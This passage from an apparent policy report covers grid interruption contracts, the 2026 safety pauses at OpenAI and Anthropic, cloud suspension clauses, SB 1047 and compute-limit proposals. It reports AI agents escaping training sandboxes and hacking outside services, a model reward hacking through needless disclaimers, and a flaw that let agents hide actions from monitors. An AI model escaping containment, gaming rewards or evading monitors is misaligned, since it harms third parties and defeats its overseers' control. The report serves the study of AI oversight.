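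A power cut under these contracts costs far less than a safety interruption. If computing falls in proportion to power, a 25% cut for three hours loses 0.75 MWh of computing per MW, worth about $1,600. A safety interruption that stops all computing for two weeks loses 336 MWh per MW, worth about $700,000, which is six times the yearly saving that PJM offered. After a grid cut, the data centre can also resume the same work without showing that it is safe.

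### Texas makes cuts a condition of connection

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes interruption compulsory for new data centres. Utility Dive reports that data centres and other large customers without a critical function must accept cuts when the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has to disconnect customers to keep the grid from failing. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the rule covers customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. The law also created a voluntary demand-response programme for customers of 75 MW or more, who can reduce their use or switch to backup generators.

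State regulators first applied the law in July 2026 to a data centre that wanted to connect alongside a power plant. They approved the project on condition that the data centre could cut its entire load within 30 minutes in an emergency. Utility Dive reports that the regulators also barred the data centre from paid demand-response programmes tied to the arrangement. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) explains that ERCOT can require a cut larger than the neighbouring plant's output. If a 300 MW data centre shared a site with a 200 MW plant, ERCOT could require it to cut all 300 MW.

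The data centre therefore gets permission to connect, but no payment for that obligation. It also gets a decision by a fixed deadline, because the state rule in the Texas Register (2026) gives ERCOT 120 days to study such a project and the regulators another 60 days to decide. Since new data centres can't avoid the obligation by paying more, the Texas law doesn't show what they would have accepted voluntarily.

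### PJM tries again

In July 2026, PJM's capacity auction reached its price cap of $325 per MW per day and still left the region about 6,800 MW short. On 27 July, PJM's board decided to ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national electricity regulator, to approve a new version of the 2025 idea. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, a large customer could connect without bringing its own power supply, but PJM would order it to cut its power use in a shortage.

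The plan would have applied to new sites of 50 MW or more that hadn't secured enough supply by June 2027. PJM would again have cut power to these sites first, before turning to demand-response customers. This time it offered to pay customers for actual cuts, at half the hourly penalty rate that applies to demand response in a grid emergency, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. The 2025 offer had instead reduced the customer's bill whether or not PJM cut the supply.

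On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on the grounds that it intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate against large customers (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC also objected that PJM appeared to be deciding which retail customers would lose power and what they would be paid (T&D World, *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*). It did approve a registry of large customers. One commissioner, David Rosner, thought data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. He thought this should happen only after voluntary demand response had run out, and under rules set by the states (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

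The plan failed mainly because PJM lacked the authority to carry it out, so its rejection is weak evidence of whether data centres would have accepted the terms. PJM had already told Reuters that it couldn't cut off individual sites itself and would have to rely on utilities and states.

PJM also proposed a special auction to buy the missing supply. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026) reports that FERC accepted the proposal on 29 September but suspended it for five months. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large new customers. Analysts cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) said PJM might then need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW. Much of the expected shortage evidently depended on data centres that might not arrive on schedule.

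The federal government can also act without offering a discount. In May 2026, an emergency order from the Department of Energy let PJM call on large customers with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Another order in October let PJM use backup generation for four days.

### Faster connection or cheaper power

A new data centre may have to wait for the utility to build power lines and substations before it can connect. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new services to customers who share a site with a power plant and can limit how much they draw from the grid. Two of the services show the difference between speed and price as an incentive:

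- An interim service lets the customer connect before the utility has finished its upgrades, as long as it accepts cuts until then. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* says that FERC saw delays in getting ordinary service as a key reason why data centres were moving next to power plants.
- A non-firm service, which the customer can use only when the grid has room and isn't in an emergency, carries no charge for generating capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

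Customers' choices between these services would test fairly directly which incentive matters more. But the Data Center Coalition objected to the terms PJM proposed for the services in 2026. Construction Owners' *PJM Data Center Colocation Plan Faces Backlash* quotes its complaint that the terms "will not enable commercially viable arrangements". Early access evidently doesn't make every set of terms acceptable.

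The operators' statements suggest that connection speed matters more to them than price. PJM's 2025 proposal offered a saving of $118,625 per MW, but Amazon asked PJM to drop it and find ways for data centres to bring their own energy resources voluntarily in exchange for a faster connection. Google says in *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* that flexibility lets large customers connect more quickly and reduces the need for new power plants and lines. These statements are weaker evidence than signed contracts, and Google's contracts may include a good price as well. PJM's offer could also have become compulsory, and Amazon may have objected to that more than to the price.

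At $2,100 of computing revenue per MWh, connecting one month earlier would earn a data centre about $1.5 million per MW, as much as PJM's 2025 discount would save in 13 years. The operator has to pay for GPUs and everything else out of that revenue, but even if only 10% were profit, the month would be worth about $150,000 per MW, more than a full year of the discount. An operator whose GPUs have already arrived but have no power would gain much more.

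A customer who can already get an uninterrupted supply will accept cuts only if the discount covers the lost computing. But a customer who would otherwise wait a year for power can connect now, lose 200 hours to cuts in that year, and still run 98% of the time. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer waiting for scarce GPUs.

An early connection has a weakness as an incentive, because the data centre gets the benefit at the start and its owner then has a strong reason to try to avoid the cuts. Texas regulators dealt with this by requiring a physical disconnection if the data centre doesn't reduce its load itself. PJM's interim service needs such a rule less, because the cuts end when the utility finishes the upgrades. A right to halt dangerous training would have to last much longer, since later runs may be more dangerous.

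## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their training for safety reasons, not because another customer wanted the machines or a grid operator was short of power. Large developers evidently do halt training without being offered a discount, although in these cases each company chose what to stop and when to resume.

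### What each pause stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage that follows pretraining on text. The model attempts tasks, such as finding a bug in a program, and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks require the model to run code, so it can attack real computers during training. Developers try to prevent this by running the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what the model can reach.

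In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

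On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance. The company held back its largest planned RL run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and scoring rules. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed a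 manual review, and others were on hold until a better version of the program that detects escapes was ready.

In September, an OpenAI agent escaped a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the company had left a few outside connections open after July for logging and similar services. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost all of those services. It fixed them, decided to train its frontier models without internet access and resumed on 1 October. It disclosed this three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

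*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. The company wanted more time to improve the model's safeguards. It also suspended public releases of new frontier models.

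| Pause | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor, plus manual review for some |
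| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security fixes and no internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Planned for January if Anthropic is satisfied |

*Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that neither company stopped everything in August. Stopping only the riskiest work can make sense because, unlike a provider that takes back only some of the machines, a developer can remove a dangerous set of tasks, along with the risk from them, and use the machines for other work. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August and moved its safety research to the new environments first. OpenAI's posts don't give the number of idle GPUs, so assuming that all of them were idle could overstate the waste.

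A safety problem can also force a developer to discard completed training. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was reward hacking, which means getting high scores without doing the tasks as intended. For example, the model kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The latest checkpoint already contained the bad behaviour, so Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned it, and changed the environments. Those three days are 288 times the 15 minutes lost to an average machine failure in the earlier Llama 3 example.

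### What triggers a pause

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of spotting the activity, and expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. About an hour could therefore pass before anyone has to stop the run.

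The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when nobody knows what has happened. An hour would be much faster than OpenAI's response in July. The company's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and that OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. The company admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

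Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's post, staff decide whether to pause. The research team, which may want its experiment to finish, is one of the teams that judge the alert. The post doesn't say what happens if the teams disagree, or whether a senior manager can overrule them.

When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's monitor automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. It doesn't stop the whole training run. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in RL so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it.

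Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed RL environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It doesn't name anyone outside the company who could insist that a flag be upheld.

Some right to override monitors is hard to avoid, because they make mistakes. OpenAI expects the monitor on its released Astra model to stop some legitimate work. ChatGPT users may be asked to review the action before continuing, while tasks that other companies' software runs through OpenAI's API stop. A training contract would need a similar procedure for false alarms, run by someone who doesn't lose money from delays.

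### Why the companies paused

The August and September pauses followed security incidents, which the companies give as their main reason for pausing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it had to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". A company that has just discovered a flaw in its sandbox that allows escape has an obvious reason to fix it before resuming training.

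Legal risk may also have been a reason for pausing, since breaking into other companies' computers can lead to lawsuits and investigations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But OpenAI didn't cite legal liability as a reason in its August and September posts, and neither did Anthropic in its August post.

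Nolan reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, but its effect is hard to isolate because the incidents had already given both companies a strong reason to act.

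Customers could encourage or discourage a pause, because they want models that don't attack other people's computers but may leave for a competitor if better models arrive late. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of a slowdown had worried some startups and that its effect on the two companies' planned share sales was unclear. Anthropic went public on 19 November and announced the delay in pretraining 11 days later.

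Another explanation is reputation. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety, without slowing down enough to lose customers. Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. OpenAI found and fixed real weaknesses during its September pause, so a wish to look responsible doesn't make a pause fake. But a company with that motive might be less willing to pause when nobody outside would notice.

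OpenAI's August and September posts and Anthropic's August post don't mention a price, a discount, a cloud provider's terms or any payment for stopping. The same is true of Nolan's comparison of the August pauses and the reports on the September pause in Business Standard and The Straits Times.

A developer can still gain financially from a pause, because an incident would be expensive. Looking only at its own finances, it should pause if

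fall in the chance of an incident × its loss from an incident > its cost of pausing

Suppose a two-week pause costs $40 million, as in the earlier invented example, and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 15% to 5%. If an incident would cost the developer $500 million, the pause saves it $50 million on average, so it needs no discount to pause. If an incident would cost the developer $300 million and other people another $300 million, the pause is worth $60 million in total but only $30 million to the developer. The developer would keep training unless someone paid it at least $10 million to pause.

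The 2026 pauses probably belong to the first case. The companies had just suffered embarrassing incidents, and they could see which weaknesses to fix. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a developer would stop without being paid when most of the danger fell on other people.

### What was said about the cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no amount, and the phrase covers the engineering work as well as the time lost. Anthropic's August post gives no cost for its pause either. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests, as a guess, that pausing RL was plausibly much more expensive than pausing the cyber evaluations.

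OpenAI says the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. If that activity used 10,000 GPUs, the monitoring would need the equivalent of another 2,000. After ten weeks, it would have used as much computing as a two-week pause would leave unused on the original 10,000, so a permanent safeguard can take up more computing than a short pause.

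Pausing also takes staff time. In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. It froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. During the November delay, it moved dozens more engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with over 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

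The companies kept selling their existing models. tbreak notes that the August pause covered training but not inference, so OpenAI's customers in the United Arab Emirates could keep using the models they had. The pause hurt the company by delaying new models.

Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks if its rivals kept going. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up part of the delay. He also had a reason to stress the sacrifice, since he was asking other companies to accept similar limits.

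### The promise to pause and the role of rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It did so in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning, about what would happen if one developer paused while others did not. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

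The new policy relies on public disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments, and a report on risks every three to six months. Anthropic accepts that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it. No outsider could have enforced the old promise either, but breaking it would have been easier to see than missing one goal among many.

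Anthropic paused training six months after withdrawing its promise to do so. The two decisions are consistent, because a company that pauses voluntarily can first check its position relative to its rivals, and can restart if they catch up. A safety clause in a computing contract would remove that freedom by committing the company in advance, so a developer that pauses voluntarily might still refuse to sign one.

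Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one. Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's report describes a pause that would apply to leading laboratories in several countries at once, with a way to verify that each had stopped. A joint pause would reduce the commercial cost to each developer, since its competitors would lose time too.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The essay also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. OpenAI was evidently willing to follow a rival's promise within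 days, but admitting evaluators delays a developer far less than stopping a large run does.

Labs have gone less far in matching each other on speed. After Anthropic announced its November delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. UA.News doesn't report that they delayed a run in response. Freedom Bunker cites critics who point out that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have finished training those models before the calls to slow down, so the releases are weak evidence of how fast it is training the next ones.

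Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can help develop later ones, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to investor pressure to keep up with competitors. That explanation fits Amodei's argument that a company can accept less delay when it acts alone than when its rivals must wait too.

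### The case against slowing down

Some critics think the calls for a slowdown are a mistake. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but never addresses how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects rules written for rich laboratories to protect them from new competitors. These are mainly objections to regulation, since a company could pause voluntarily without giving officials any power. But they would also apply to a safety clause if the person with the right to halt a run had political or commercial reasons to do so.

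Others object that China would keep going, so an American pause might hand the lead to developers who take fewer precautions. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes him as calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks a safe outcome needs many years, far longer than the American lead.

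Delay can also harm the public that a pause is meant to protect. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could speed up such cures. People could die because of a six-week delay to a model that would have helped find a treatment, although nobody can say which delays would have this effect. Whoever decides on a halt should count this harm along with the developer's losses.

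The September pause is some evidence that stopping training can be worthwhile. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. The company might have found the same flaws without pausing, but the models in training could have found them first. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that none of the routes to the internet was trivial to exploit while evading its monitors, so the danger of continuing to train may have been moderate.

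### What the outside evaluators can do

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluate its models and safety practices. According to UA.News, embedded evaluators check on site how well a company follows its security rules. They could find a problem that the company hadn't disclosed, which would make a pause more likely if the company cared about its reputation, but finding a problem doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

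On 22 October 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models three weeks before the results were published.

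Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic did write strict conditions for its April reorganisation, which each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. A contract could set similar conditions for restarting a run and have an outside evaluator check them.

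*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. So far they have done so voluntarily, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to begin pretraining.

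## Laws, cloud terms and proposals for stopping a training run from outside

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves when to pause because almost no one outside the companies had a clear right to make them. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machines, but its contract gives it that right mainly to protect itself and other people's systems. None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York expressly lets an authority halt a training run. Two proposals would change that, one through cloud companies and the other through chips.

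### Suspension clauses in cloud contracts

AWS's standard customer agreement, updated in June 2026, lets the company suspend a customer immediately on giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use of the service poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm the systems of AWS or other customers, could expose someone to legal liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS can also suspend a customer who has seriously breached the agreement, stopped paying or become insolvent.

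Dangerous training isn't on the list, but some of it would qualify. If a model broke out of its sandbox during training and attacked other companies, AWS could cite the security risk and the possible liability. The case is weaker if a test has only shown that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody has been harmed yet. AWS probably wouldn't know about the test unless the developer or an evaluator told it, because it promises not to look at customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law.

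When AWS suspends an account, the customer bears nearly all the loss. It owes whatever fees AWS bills during the suspension, gets no service credits and can't claim for lost profits. AWS may choose not to bill for the time after a suspension unless it reinstates the account. This creates the wrong incentive for a safety halt, because a developer that showed its run was safe and resumed could receive a bill it might have avoided by not resuming.

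The developer could also lose its checkpoint in a long halt. If the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days of the suspension, AWS may end the contract immediately. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's data in place for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause. A safety clause would need to guarantee that the checkpoint survives.

AWS may also end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A government could therefore ask AWS to stop a run, and AWS could agree without breaching its contract. AWS could also refuse, and it would have a commercial reason to, because using the clause would mean losing the customer rather than pausing one job.

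Law Insider, which collects contract language, has found the same Oracle suspension clause in 62 contracts, including some for its NetSuite business software. Under the clause, Oracle gives advance notice when it can, keeps the customer's data available and tries to restore the service promptly once the problem is fixed. The customer must keep paying during the suspension. Oracle's GPU customers may have different terms, and a developer spending billions on either company's machines would presumably negotiate its own. But both standard clauses put the cost of a suspension on the customer, as a GPU company's lenders would want.

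### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required an off switch for training. It passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and had to write a safety protocol describing when it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. That is much broader than the pauses of 2026, when the companies kept selling their existing models. A developer that would lose its sales as well as its training time has a strong reason to set a very high threshold for a shutdown.

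The bill let developers choose those conditions but required them to follow the protocol as written. If a model met one of the conditions and the developer carried on, the state's Attorney General could have sued. However, the bill also let developers change the protocol and gave them 30 days to publish a material change, so a developer could have loosened a condition first and announced it afterwards.

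No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction, arguing that the developer had broken the law. A developer that took reasonable care might not have broken the law, even if it produced a dangerous model.

The Attorney General could also seek penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These were capped at 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On a $100 million run, the maximum first penalty would be $10 million, the cost of half a week's delay in the earlier hypothetical example, which assumed $20 million a week. The injunction and the damages the bill also allowed would have been stronger threats.

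Operators of large computing clusters had separate duties under the bill. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and method of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. An analysis by the California State Assembly treated this ability as part of the "know your customer" rules, which resemble banks' identity checks. The bill didn't specify when an operator had to shut down the machines, who could order it to do so, or who would pay for the idle machines.

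These duties were weak in other ways too. The penalty for an operator's first violation would have been at most $50,000, or about 23 minutes of revenue from a cluster of 16,384 H100s at CoreWeave's list price. The rules covered only clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 25,000 H100s at the chip's fastest rated speed. They would have excluded a cluster of 16,384 H100s, although it could train a covered model in about six months.

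### Why the governor vetoed it

In its *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the California Governor's Office objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) adds that Newsom wanted a law to consider whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criticisms are about how people use a finished model. They are weak reasons to reject an off switch for training, because a model that escapes during training does harm before anyone has chosen a use for it.

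Another of Newsom's objections does apply to training. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, he said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A run slightly below the threshold would have needed no off switch, regardless of what the model learned. This is a reason to extend the requirement to more runs rather than drop it.

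Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, though he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. There was less of that evidence in 2024, before the escapes and attacks of 2026.

Business groups worried more about the economy. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as a centre of the industry. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li among the critics, and Newsom said he was working with her and others on alternative safeguards. The off switch would probably have cost little, since developers of large models already stop and restart training runs every few hours. Yearly audits, legal liability and uncertainty about what counted as reasonable care would have cost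 more.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, complained that the veto message faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said in a statement that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments aren't enforceable. Seventeen months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which supports his point about voluntary commitments.

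### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission substantial power over general-purpose models, mostly over their sale. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it if the provider breaks the rules or if the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about a large-scale risk. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

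Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They may learn this during training. But the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and it doesn't list a halt to training among the measures the Commission can request. The Commission could perhaps argue that further training of a model already on the market should be paused.

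SB 53, California's milder replacement for the SB 1047 bill, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It keeps the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but drops the duty to build an off switch. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals the cost of less than nine hours of delay in the $20 million example.

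New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban would not have applied to training.

| Instrument | Who may order a stop | Trigger | Notice | Does it reach training? | Who bears the loss |
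|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS standard terms | AWS | Security risk, possible liability, breach or non-payment | Immediate | Yes, on AWS machines | Customer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, or a court if the Attorney General sued | The developer's own conditions, or a breach of the law | None specified | Yes | Developer |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach, or serious concern about a large-scale risk | The Commission may hold talks first | No express power; it can restrict or withdraw a model | Developer |
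| SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | No | – |
| RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | No | – |

Today, an official who learned of a dangerous training run in California could ask the developer for an explanation and sue over a missing report. To stop the run, the official would need the developer's consent, the cloud company's cooperation or a more general legal power.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Regulators can't easily see what happens inside an AI company, but the cloud company that rents it computers already knows how many it uses and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments enlist cloud companies much as they enlist banks against money laundering. These companies would protect models from theft, keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers were doing and cut off any that broke the rules.

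Under such a scheme, a developer planning a very large run would first notify the government or obtain its approval. The cloud company would ask for proof before handing over the machines. Once the run began, it could estimate the run's size from its billing records:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. Using the chip's usual rating of about 990 trillion operations a second, the same 90-day run at 34% of peak speed would need about 38,000. By either estimate, a cloud company would need to watch very few customers.

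The cloud company could also look at power use and traffic between machines, which help distinguish training from inference. If its figures didn't match what the developer had declared, it could ask for an explanation, inform the regulator, slow the job or switch it off. It could also pause a run that had used more computation than the government had approved. Heim and colleagues would let the developer appeal.

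None of these measurements shows whether a model is dangerous. The cloud company can't tell what data the developer used, or how the model did on a safety test, without reading the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a certain test and got a certain result without revealing anything else, but the technique needs further development. For now, the cloud company could act on the size of a run or on missing paperwork, but someone else would have to tell it that the model had become dangerous.

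Heim and colleagues judge that cloud companies can easily cut off a customer's whole account but would have to see the customer's code or data to single out a particular model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only the riskiest training. A cloud company couldn't do that without the developer's help.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report large training runs. Under the order and the rules proposed to implement it, the government could also make cloud companies restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and the power to restrict customers didn't cover American developers. They concluded that the government would probably need new legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

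### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international system, called the Compute Pause Button, that would block any training run above a set amount of computation. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

Computation was chosen as the trigger for stopping a run because tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that someone thought to look for. Computation is easy to measure, and a limit on it can stop a run before the danger appears. But the limit also stops large runs that would have been harmless and lets small dangerous ones continue.

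The limit would have to fall as training methods improved. If researchers found a way to reach the same test scores with half the computation, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would allow models it was meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, using broad tests of ability to judge how much less computation a given level of performance now takes.

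They describe several ways to build the limit into hardware:

| Mechanism | Effect on training | Estimated development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down when its licensed budget runs out | Within a year, using firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Owners might alter the firmware or forge a licence |
| Computation caps | A secure processor halts the run at the limit | Several years | Developers might split one run into many |
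| Fixed sets of chips | Limits on connections keep clusters small | Less than a year | Newer methods can train well over slow connections |
| Model locking | None; the developer needs a key to release the finished model | One to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |

Offline licensing is the proposal most like an interruptible contract. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of calculations. When the budget ran out, the owner would need a new licence, which the regulator could refuse if the risk had risen or the owner had ignored safety rules. The regulator could respond to an alarming test result as well as to the size of a run. The chip would not need an internet connection, because someone could deliver the licence on a physical device.

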